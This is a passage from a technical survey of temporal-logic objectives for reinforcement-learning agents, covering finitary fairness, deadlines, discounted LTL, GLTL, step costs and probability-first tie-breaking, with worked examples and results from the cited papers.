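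*Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger, 1998) studies the requirement that each trace have its own bound. In its example, a scheduler decides at each step which of two processes, l and r, runs next. A schedule is fair if both run infinitely often, and k-bounded if neither runs more than k times in a row. The schedule l r l l r l l l r … is fair, but it isn't k-bounded for any k. Finitary fairness accepts only schedules that are k-bounded for some k. The same idea applied to GF X requires a k such that every stretch of k steps contains X, but it leaves F X unchanged.

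An unstated limit doesn't help an overseer. For each fixed k, the k-bounded schedules form a safety property, but the set of all schedules bounded by some k is not one, because after a million l's in a row, the limit might still be two million.

Finitary fairness can make a large difference to what a system can achieve, though. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that under ordinary fairness, no program can ensure that computers in a network without timing guarantees reach agreement if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger show that under finitary fairness, programs can ensure agreement however many computers fail, even when the programs are written without knowing the limit. This assumption also simplifies proofs, because one can store the unknown limit in a variable and count down from it, which provides the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs.

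### The loop argument

Many systems that meet an "eventually" goal turn out to have a limit already. Take a system with N states, whose current state determines whether there is a request or a grant, and suppose that every trace satisfies G(request → F grant). Then every grant arrives within N steps:

1. Suppose some request is still unanswered after N steps. The N + 1 states from the request onwards then contain no grant.
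2. The system has only N states, so two of these N + 1 must be the same.
3. The system can therefore repeat the stretch between them forever, which gives a trace on which the request never receives a grant.
4. That contradicts the assumption that every trace satisfies the goal.

Alur and Henzinger use the same reasoning to prove that a scheduler with k states that produces only fair schedules is k-bounded.

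When the system contains an agent, its memory counts towards the number of states. Like the a/b agent with finite memory, a deterministic agent with m memory states in the button machine either presses within m steps or never presses. An overseer who knows m can therefore refute F done from a finite record, but knowing only that the agent's memory is finite is not enough.

The argument fails for some formulas. Kupferman and colleagues give a system with three states and the goal FG q. In the first state q holds, and the system can stay there forever or leave after any number of steps. If it leaves, it passes through a second state, where q fails, and then stays forever in a third, where q holds. Every trace satisfies FG q, since it either stays in the first state or ends in the third. But no k bounds the wait until q holds permanently, because the system can loop in the first state k times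 before it leaves.

Repeating that loop forever doesn't produce a violation here, because a trace that never leaves the first state has q at every step and so satisfies G q from the start. Unlike a grant, which depends only on the current state, G q also depends on everything that comes later.

Kupferman and colleagues handle such formulas without searching for k by dividing each trace into alternating green and red blocks. They require that the colours keep alternating forever and that every prompt event occur in the current block, the next block, or the step right after that. Ordinary LTL can express both conditions, but they guarantee only that each block is finite. When a designer is building a controller, the loop argument also limits the length of the blocks. A controller with n states can't produce blocks longer than n + 1 steps, so no wait exceeds 2n + 2 steps. The worst-case complexity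 of building controllers and checking existing systems is no higher than for LTL.

A limit can also be impossible to guarantee because someone else controls the delay. In another of their examples, a lamp must be on whenever a switch is on, go off the first time the switch does, and eventually stay on for good. A controller can do this by turning the lamp off once, but whoever holds the switch can delay that moment beyond any limit k. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) makes the same point about software processes. Promptness cannot in general be guaranteed if the scheduler can delay a process without limit, so the paper considers prompt goals only for bounded schedulers.

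### Deadlines under chance

The loop argument assumes that every trace succeeds, which is rarely true when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent attempts a task at every step and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. Then F done has probability 1, even though the trace of endless failures violates it. But the probability of success within k steps is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is below 1 for every k.

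For a single task this hardly matters, since with k = 10 the agent meets the deadline with probability 0.999. It matters more when the agent has to meet every deadline in a long series:

| Deadline k | One task | All of 1,000 tasks | All of 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.38 | practically 0 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.999999999 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

Ten extra steps per task are enough for a series about a thousand times as long. For an endless series, no k is enough, since the agent misses infinitely many deadlines with probability 1. Similarly, Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler that tosses a fair coin at every step is fair with probability 1 and bounded with probability 0.

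*Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) studies how well an agent in an MDP can meet such recurring deadlines. In the paper's terms, a request opens a window and an answer closes it. The "fixed" objective requires that, from some point on, every window close within λ steps (λ is not a discount factor here). The "bounded" objective requires only that some such λ exist for each trace.

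Their first example is a chain in which a request leads to a waiting state. At each step in that state, the process moves to a grant with probability 1/2, and after the grant it starts again. Every trace meets the classical condition that if requests recur forever, grants do too. Even a trace that waits forever meets it, because it contains only finitely many requests. Yet the fixed objective has probability 0 for every λ, and so does the bounded one.

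Within an end component, the best achievable probability of either objective is always 0 or 1. To find out which, Brihaye and colleagues suppose that an opponent picks the outcome of every chance event. If the agent could still meet the objective, the probability is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Chance is as harmful as an opponent here because the agent stays in the component forever, so every finite run of bad luck keeps recurring. The agent's best policy is therefore to maximise its probability of reaching a component where it would beat the opponent. Brihaye and colleagues can compute such a policy in polynomial time for request-and-grant goals.

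This suits a controller that must stop missing deadlines once it has settled, but not an endless series of coin-toss tasks, where an agent that tries at every step and an agent that never tries both score 0. Those tasks need a weaker requirement, such as finishing each one within ten steps with probability at least 0.999.

Brihaye and colleagues leave out the variant in which each trace may have its own limit but the limit applies from the first step. Suppose an agent starts one point in debt and makes fair bets of one point until it has cleared the debt. It succeeds with probability 1, but no fixed number of bets is enough on every trace, and the agent needs unlimited memory to track how much it owes. If it loses each bet with probability 0.6, its chance of clearing the debt falls to 2/3. So even whether it succeeds with probability 1 depends on the exact probabilities of the bets, which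 is unusual for questions about MDPs.

### What a deadline does to waiting

With a reliable button and k ≥ 2 steps left, waiting and pressing both have success probability 1. With one step left, pressing still has probability 1, but waiting has probability 0. An agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting therefore presses at the last step and succeeds. The deadline removes the waiting loop because each wait leads to a state with fewer steps left, so the Bellman equations have only one solution. But the agent has no reason to act before the last step.

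If the button is unreliable, each wait costs something. Suppose each press works with probability 1/2 and the agent can try again:

| Steps left | Success if it presses at every step | Success if it waits once first | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.938 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The loss from waiting doubles with every step, so early waits barely reduce the chance of success. If a learner can't detect differences below 0.01 and waits when in doubt, it starts pressing with six steps left and succeeds with probability 0.984. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, it would wait through the first 994.

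A deadline also helps when the agent gets more reward by waiting. With discounted reward, the a/b agent had no optimal policy for F b. If it has to write b by step 10, its best policy is to write b at step 10 and a at every other step, which earns 9.61 out of a possible 10 with λ = 0.9. With long-run average reward, a rule that every ten letters must include a b lowers the best possible average from 1 to 0.9. But the agent no longer needs infinite memory, because it can reach that average by writing b at every tenth step.

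Unlike a discount, a deadline treats all delays up to k as equal and anything later as complete failure. An agent might have to choose between a gamble that succeeds at once with probability 0.9 and a route that is certain to succeed but takes 100 steps. With k = 100 it takes the certain route, and with k = 99 it gambles. Once the deadline has passed, F≤k done gives the agent no reason to act. A designer who still wants the button pressed has to add F done as a second goal, which again allows the agent to postpone forever.

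### Deadlines that move

Suppose the agent can also choose "extend", which resets the counter to ten. Extending from any state with time left preserves a success probability of 1. An agent that always waits until one step is left and then extends never misses a deadline, but it also never presses. It is back in a waiting loop, which now passes through ten states instead of one.

A cap on the number of extensions solves this, because the original deadline plus all the permitted extensions is one longer deadline. A risk of refusal also helps, because each request then lowers the agent's chance of success. Requiring an overseer's approval is not enough if the overseer approves whenever the agent can still succeed, because that is true at every request, just as it was each time the agent chose to wait.

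Deadlines can also move by accident. If an agent plans to press "within ten steps" and restarts the count whenever it reconsiders, it always has ten steps left. The same thing happens if a designer restarts the request counter at every new request. If requests arrive every five steps and the limit is ten, the counter never reaches the limit, and the agent can leave all the requests unanswered. Counting from the oldest pending request avoids this.

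### Choosing the number

If k is too small, no policy can meet the deadline. An agent six steps from its target with a deadline of five scores 0 whatever it does, so the score gives it no reason to move toward the target. If k is too large, the agent may idle, the state space grows, and learning can require many more samples.

Where nothing depends on chance, the smallest workable k is the length of the shortest route. For recurring requests, Brihaye and colleagues suggest using binary search to find the smallest achievable λ in each end component. Where chance matters, k depends on how much risk of failure the designer accepts. In the earlier example, one action reaches the target with probability 0.5, and the other leads to a state that the agent leaves for the target with probability one in a million at each step. The agent needs about 4.6 million steps to succeed with probability 0.99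 by the second route. If the deadline is below about 693,000 steps, the first action is better. The choice of k therefore determines which action is right, and someone who doesn't know the environment's probabilities can't work out in advance which action a given k favors.

### Tacit deadlines

Designers often set a deadline without meaning to. As noted earlier, training in fixed-length episodes can make an agent hurry even when its reward scheme doesn't. Whatever formula the designer wrote, such training rewards something like F≤T done, where T is the episode length.

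The effect of a deadline depends on whether the agent can count steps. If it can, it can wait until the last step to press. A memoryless agent that can't count steps has to press with the same probability p at every step, so it meets a deadline of T steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. This is highest at p = 1, so its best policy is to press at once. Withholding the step count can therefore make an agent act promptly, but it also prevents the agent from changing tactics when time runs short.

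Some researchers use a logic that matches finite episodes, LTL on finite traces. It has the same operators as LTL, but F X means that X happens before the trace ends, so the end of the trace serves as the deadline. Repeated goals lose their usual meaning, since GF X and FG X both reduce to "X holds at the last step". If X is "the lamp is on", a lamp that blinks all day satisfies both formulas as long as it is on at the last step.

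*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses this logic because episodes are finite. It turns each formula into a monitor that issues rewards as the episode unfolds. In the simple version, the monitor for F done gives a reward of 0 until "done" occurs and 1 at every step after that. If an episode of 100 steps continues after success, an agent that succeeds at step 10 collects about 90 and one that succeeds at step 90 collects about 10, although both satisfy the formula equally. The paper's main contribution is a version that gives partial credit between 0 and 1. For "eventually", this monitor keeps the highest value reached so far.

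### Training agents to meet a deadline

In *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that designers often confuse rewarding speed with rewarding an agent for meeting a deadline. Their example is essentially the button machine with a deadline of two steps. Moving at once and waiting one step both meet the deadline, but only moving at once is "as soon as possible". They prove that if some policy meets the deadline from every starting point, the fastest policies do too.

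That result applies to systems without randomness. Suppose one route takes one step with probability 0.9 and twenty steps otherwise, while another always takes five. The first is faster on average, at 2.9 steps, but it misses a five-step deadline one time in ten, while the second always meets it.

The simplest reward for punctuality gives the agent 10 if it is at the target at the deadline. On a long route, a learner may never find that reward. The usual solution is to reward each step of progress as well, but with discounting this favours agents that progress early. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the progress rewards after arrival, spread over the remaining steps, so that every punctual policy receives 10 in total. To do this, they add the remaining time, the past rewards and an arrival flag to the state. They deliberately make acting and waiting equally rewarding, which causes trouble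 when there is no deadline. It is safe here because the agent tracks the remaining time, and at the last step waiting is no longer as good as acting.

In a variant where the total reward is 10 for meeting the deadline and −10 for missing it, a policy that meets it with probability P has an expected reward of 20P − 10. If a learner finds a policy whose expected reward is within 1 of the best possible, that policy's probability of meeting the deadline is within 0.05 of the best possible. A PAC guarantee on reward therefore also gives a PAC guarantee on the probability of meeting the deadline.

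They tested the method on a simulated electric motor that has to turn to a target position without entering an unsafe region. The figures are the percentages of test runs that arrived in time and stayed safe:

| Deadline (steps) | Deadline reward | Reward from signal temporal logic | Distance-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 9.4 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |

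The deadline reward has a clear advantage when time is short, but almost none over the logic-based reward at 30 steps. With the loosest deadline, training was also slightly faster with the logic-based reward, possibly because the method of Liu and colleagues has to learn over a larger state space. The motor is a small linear system with three state variables, so these results are weak evidence about harder tasks. They also count arrivals at step 1 and step 15 alike, so they show whether the agents met the deadline but not how long they put off moving.

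## Discounted satisfaction, step costs and expected time

A designer who wants an agent to reach its goal promptly, without choosing a deadline, can make the objective depend on how long the agent takes. Delay can lower the value of reaching the goal, add a penalty for each step, or be used only to choose between policies that are equally likely to succeed.

### When "eventually" loses value with time

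Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, give a formula a value between 0 and 1 on each trace, whereas ordinary LTL allows only "true" or "false". They object that a deadline divides the future into a few zones, while the difference between near and far is gradual. Their logic keeps the ordinary operators and adds discounted ones, each with a discounting function η that falls with every step and tends to 0, such as η(n) = λⁿ or η(n) = 1/(n + 1).

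Discounted "eventually X" has the value η(n) if X first holds n steps after the start, and 0 if X never holds. The examples below use η(n) = λⁿ and write the operator as F_λ.

Any press satisfies F done, however late, but never pressing violates it. Discounting removes this jump, because the value of F_λ done shrinks towards 0 as the press comes later and is 0 if the agent never presses. Each wait multiplies the value by λ, so pressing at once is the only best policy.

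Discounting also resembles a deadline. With λ = 0.99, F_λ done has a value of at least 0.5 exactly when "done" holds within 68 steps. Almagor and colleagues use such cutoffs to check whether every trace of a system reaches a given value, since events after some point cannot affect the answer. With exponential discounting, this check is no harder in the worst case than checking ordinary LTL. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some questions undecidable, even with a single discounting function.

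The value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values, which still allows some postponement. Suppose a robot has two errands, one it could finish at step 1 and one it cannot finish before step 100. It can put off the first errand until step 100 without lowering the combined value.

Discounting "always" has a worse effect. If the first collision happens at step m, G_λ ¬o has the value 1 − λᵐ, so later collisions matter less. With both operators discounted, the warehouse robot's goal is F_λ g ∧ G_λ ¬o. If λ = 0.99, a robot that delivers at step 100 scores 0.366, even if it first collides at step 46 or later. With the ordinary G, any collision reduces the score to 0.

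The same choice matters for repeated goals. If only F is discounted, G F_λ X has the value λᵏ, where k is the longest wait for X, or 0 if the waits grow without limit. This is a gradual version of a uniform bound on the waits. If G is discounted too, an agent scores 0.99996 by achieving X at every step up to step 1,000 and never again, although this violates GF X.

### Operators that expire at random

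Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, put delay into the goal by another route. In geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), "eventually X" has a random deadline. At each step without X, the operator expires with probability μ, and the goal then fails. If X first holds n steps after the start, the operator has to survive n steps, which has probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. With λ = 1 − μ, this is λⁿ, the value of F_λ X. (The paper's worked example for "always" uses μ for the probability of survival instead.)

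Discounting makes an agent prompt because it acts like a random deadline. If the deadline were fixed, the agent could wait until the last step. With μ = 0.01, the random deadline comes after about 100 steps on average, but the agent never learns which step is the last, so each step it waits carries the same 1% risk of missing the deadline.

GLTL and discounted LTL value combined goals differently. GLTL operators expire independently, so their survival probabilities multiply. If a robot finishes both of its errands at step 10, with λ = 0.99, GLTL gives a value of 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, and discounted LTL gives 0.90. Postponing the quicker errand therefore always lowers the value in GLTL.

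Littman and colleagues also give an example in which a logical goal works but a simple discounted reward can fail. An agent must reach a target without ever touching a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state for one step. The other avoids it, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state that it can never leave. Only the slippery route can succeed. With a discount of 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the target, a penalty above 0.16 for each step in a bad state makes the agent choose that route if p = 0.1. If p = 0.3, no penalty works, because a trapped agent incurs it at every step. The GLTL formula ¬bad U target, with an expiring "until", fails only once, when the agent first touches a bad state. This advantage comes from the memory in the goal rather than from the discount.

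### What discounted goals demand of an agent

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study the discounted logic for agents in an MDP. Almagor and colleagues value a system by its worst trace. For an agent whose attempts each succeed with probability 1/2, that value is 0, because the agent fails forever on one trace. Alur and colleagues instead average over traces, which gives about 0.98 with λ = 0.99. They also require every temporal operator to have a discount factor below 1.

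That requirement restores the finite-sample guarantee that ordinary "eventually" goals lack. To learn within a tolerance ε, the learner only needs to look T steps ahead, where T is at least log ε/log λ and λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. Two traces that agree for the first T steps differ in value by at most ε. The smallest such T is 459 for λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, and 4,603 for λ = 0.999 and the same ε. The learner treats the task as one that lasts T steps and applies an existing PAC algorithm.

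The guarantee covers every strictly discounted formula, whether or not its operators share a discount factor. The proof establishes existence more than it provides a practical method, because its construction stores the whole history of labels. With one basic fact, there are about 10¹³⁸ possible histories of 459 steps. A designer who keeps an ordinary G for safety loses the guarantee in general, because goals of the form G X are not PAC-learnable.

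An optimal policy for a discounted formula can need more memory as the discount factor λ approaches 1. Without the discounts, G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p would be a contradiction. With them, an agent that keeps p true for k steps and then makes it false scores the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The best k is about 69 for λ = 0.99 and about 693 for λ = 0.999, and the agent has to count that many steps.

If the operators have different discount factors, the agent may need infinite memory. In the proof's example, chance holds the agent in a starting state for a while and then moves it to a state where p₁ holds. It can stay there as long as it likes before moving permanently to a state where p₂ holds. The goal F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂ favours a long stay that begins early, followed by an early arrival at p₂. For λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best stay depends on the initial delay:

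| Initial delay (steps) | Best length of stay (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 74 |
| 10 | about 127 |
| 100 | about 948 |

The initial delay has no upper limit, so no finite memory can hold all the information the agent needs. For any tolerance, though, some finite-memory policy comes within that tolerance of the best value.

When all operators share one discount factor, an optimal policy needs only finite memory, and an algorithm can compute it in a known MDP. Alur and colleagues convert the formula into a reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's value on every trace. For F_λ done, if "done" first holds at step n, the reward is 0 before step n and 1 − λ at every step from then on, giving a discounted total of λⁿ. For "φ or ψ", the machine tracks the difference between the two parts' discounted rewards so far, divided by λ once for each step taken. When this scaled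 difference reaches 1, the part with less reward can't catch up, and the machine stops tracking it.

Alur and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can compute the best policy in a known MDP when there are several discount factors, and this appears to be still unresolved. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) addresses only nearly optimal schedules, in a related logic. Exact questions about discounting are hard even without temporal operators. The target discounted-sum problem asks whether some infinite sequence, with terms from a given finite set of whole numbers, has a discounted sum exactly equal to a target t. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) solves a version with chance but describes the original as still open and as the core difficulty in many open problems about automata, games and MDPs. This does not establish whether it is also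 the obstacle for discounted LTL.

### A cost for every step

A designer can also charge the agent 1 for each step until it reaches the target and have it minimise the expected total. Tasks of this kind are known as stochastic shortest path problems. In the button machine, let C be the lowest expected cost from W. Pressing costs 1, and waiting costs 1 + C, so

C = min{1 + C, 1}.

The only solution is C = 1. Waiting is always worse by a full step, whereas under a discount the difference shrinks as γ approaches 1.

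A step cost is also stricter than requiring success with probability 1. Suppose an agent presses with probability 1/2 at the first step and, if it is still waiting, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. It eventually presses with probability 1, but its chance of still waiting after n steps is 1/(n + 1). Its expected wait is the sum of these chances, which is infinite.

If a failed run keeps incurring step costs forever, any risk of failure makes the expected cost infinite. An agent that can make success certain at a finite expected cost will therefore do so, however long that takes. But if every policy carries some risk of failure, every policy has infinite expected cost. In the machine whose button works with probability 0.8, pressing the button and waiting forever both have infinite expected cost, so the agent again has no reason to press it.

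The usual fix is to end a failed run with a finite penalty M. This gives every sensible policy a finite cost, but it lets the agent accept a higher risk of failure to finish sooner. In the slow-or-risky choice, the certain route takes 100 steps and the gamble has an average cost of 0.1M, so the agent gambles if M is below 1,000. If the certain route takes 10,000 steps, M has to exceed 100,000 to prevent the gamble, so no fixed M works in every environment, just as no fixed discount factor does.

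A finite penalty for failure can even make it optimal to fail on purpose, for example when the target is 2,000 steps away, the penalty is 1,000 and a dead end is one step away. A discounted reward for success never has this effect, because a late success is still worth more than none.

### Probability first, time second

In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) keep the satisfaction probability as the main objective and use time to choose among the policies that maximize it. Their motivating example shows that standard tools can return slow policies when the objective does not count delay. In the game Frozen Lake, a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in the ice. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Storm, a widely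 used program for analysing MDPs, returned a policy that had the highest possible chance of reaching the target but took 345 steps on average, while another policy with the same chance of success took 34.

Minimizing time is meaningful only for runs that reach the target, so Busatto-Gaston and colleagues minimize the average number of steps among successful runs, which is the conditional distance that Svoboda and colleagues used in their guarantee. This average would be a bad objective on its own, because a policy that succeeds at once with probability 0.01 would score better than one that always succeeds at step 2. Ranking policies first by their probability of success, and only then by this average, prevents the problem.

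The first stage of the method computes the highest success probability V(s) from each state and deletes every action that lowers it. As in the earlier bookkeeping, the remaining policies never reduce the achievable probability of success, but they may postpone success forever. The second stage minimises a modified objective over the remaining actions, which excludes endless loops. The whole procedure needs only two calls to existing tools and runs in polynomial time.

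The second stage can be understood as an ordinary step-cost problem in a modified environment. We get this environment by removing the states where V is 0 and multiplying the probability of each remaining transition from s to s′ by V(s′)/V(s). It describes how the original environment behaves on successful runs, and the agent can reach the target in it with certainty. In the 0.8 machine, a press now always works, so pressing takes one step and waiting first adds another. This removes the infinite costs that made the step-cost agent indifferent.

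The expected-time rule differs from the distance rule, the earlier repair that always moves closer to the goal. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing, while another always gets there in two steps. The distance rule chooses the first action because it can reach the goal directly, and takes 100 steps on average, while the expected-time rule chooses the second and takes two.

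For a reachability goal in a finite MDP, a best policy of this kind exists whenever the agent has some chance of success, but in an infinite environment it may not. For example, an agent that makes fair bets until it has cleared a debt succeeds with probability 1, but its expected time is infinite, so the tie-breaker doesn't distinguish between its options. For GF X, no step completes the goal, so the designer has to choose which time to minimize. Minimizing the wait for the first X, for example, puts no limit on the gaps between later occurrences.

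Even when the second optimum exists, it doesn't limit the length of a single run, and the length of failed runs doesn't count. It also doesn't limit how long the agent will wait for a slightly better chance of success. For example, an agent will choose certain success after ten million steps over immediate success with probability 0.999999.

The tie-breaker also applies only to exact ties, which are rare when a learner estimates probabilities from samples. A designer could treat actions as tied if their estimates differ by less than 0.001, but an agent that gives up nearly that much at each of 100 steps can lose almost 0.1 in total. Applying the tolerance to whole policies keeps the loss below 0.001, though this is harder to do while learning. Because the first objective is still an ordinary "eventually" goal, no finite-sample guarantee is possible without further knowledge of the environment.

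### The slow-or-risky choice under each remedy

The table applies each remedy to the choice between an immediate gamble that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a 100-step route that is certain to succeed. The last column shows how an optimal agent behaves in the button machine.

| Remedy | Gamble | Certain route | Choice | Reliable button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability alone | 0.9 | 1 | slow | may wait forever |
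| Probability first, expected time second | 0.9 | 1 | slow | presses at once |
| Step cost, failed runs pay forever | infinite cost | cost 100 | slow | presses at once |
| Step cost, failure penalty of 500 | cost 50 | cost 100 | risky | presses at once |
| Discounted LTL or GLTL, λ = 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.37 | risky | presses at once |
| Discounted LTL or GLTL, λ = 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.905 | slow | presses at once |
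| Deadline of 50 steps | 0.9 | 0 | risky | may wait until the deadline |
| Deadline of 100 steps | 0.9 | 1 | slow | may wait until the deadline |

Only probability first and the unlimited step cost press at once and also choose the certain route however long it is. The unlimited step cost gives no guidance when success can't be made certain, so probability first, with its tie-breaker, is the best remedy for a designer who knows the environment and cares about success above all. If a late success really is worth less, the gamble isn't a mistake, and the designer can state that preference explicitly in discounted LTL or GLTL.

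### Measuring speed in experiments

Jackermeier and Abate reported that their system, DeepLTL, improved both satisfaction probability and efficiency. DeepLTL also uses its discount to choose a plan. Given a new formula, it lists the ways to satisfy the automaton as sequences of events to reach and events to avoid. A neural network estimates the discounted return of each sequence from the agent's current position, and the agent follows the sequence with the highest estimate.

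The agent uses the same estimate to weigh safety against speed. In one of the paper's examples, it must reach a green or a yellow region and never enter a blue one, and yellow is the safer choice. If heading for green carried a 10% risk of entering blue and heading for yellow carried none, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would choose yellow only if reaching it took at most ten steps more than reaching green.

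*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) applies a discounted "eventually" to robot arms. It uses recorded episodes to estimate how far a robot is from completing its task, not to train it to act faster. A state k steps from completion has the value 1 − 2γᵏ, which is −1 at the goal and approaches 1 as k grows. This is a rescaled discounted "eventually", and it can be converted back into a number of steps. With γ = 0.993, used for two of the paper's three tasks, a value of 0 means the robot is about 99 steps from completion.

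The recordings end at a fixed time limit, so a robot that hasn't succeeded by then might have succeeded later, but standard evaluation methods count the episode as a failure. Wang and colleagues first compute values from the successful episodes. If a state in a timed-out episode resembles one from which a robot later succeeded, they give it that state's value and use it to estimate the values of the states before it.

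They tested this on two simulated tasks with robot-control models (placing a bowl on a plate and a square nut on a peg) and on cloth folding by a human who operated a real arm remotely. Each simulated task had 200 training and 100 test episodes, and the cloth task had 150 and 20, with successes and time-outs in equal numbers. The success score is the percentage of frames near the end of successful episodes for which the method correctly predicts completion within the time it actually took. The failure score is the percentage of frames in timed-out episodes for which the method predicts more steps than the task normally needs. The table gives success and failure scores averaged over five training runs:

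| Task | Full method | Without borrowed values | Temporal-difference learning | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 98.0 / 92.4 | 84.0 / 97.7 | 76.7 / 99.7 | 70.1 / 99.9 |
| Square nut | 72.8 / 89.1 | 62.8 / 92.2 | 59.4 / 92.7 | 56.3 / 93.4 |
| Cloth | 64.3 / 92.3 | 30.4 / 97.1 | 23.9 / 6.4 | 20.0 / 99.1 |

The two standard methods on the right learn from a cost of 1 per step and a large penalty for failure. The full method has the highest success score on every task, but its failure score is somewhat lower as a result. Each score under-penalizes one kind of error, so the two need to be read together. For example, a method that always predicted "one step left" would get a perfect success score and a failure score of 0. The failure score also gives credit for pessimistic predictions about robots that merely ran out of time.

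A single discounted value can't distinguish a slow robot from an unreliable one. With γ = 0.993, a state from which the robot is certain to finish in 100 steps has a value of about 0.01. A state from which it finishes at once with probability 0.9, and otherwise never finishes, has an average value of −0.8, which converts to about 15 steps. An engineer who read these values as distances would conclude that the robot was closer to finishing in the second state, even though it might never finish from there.
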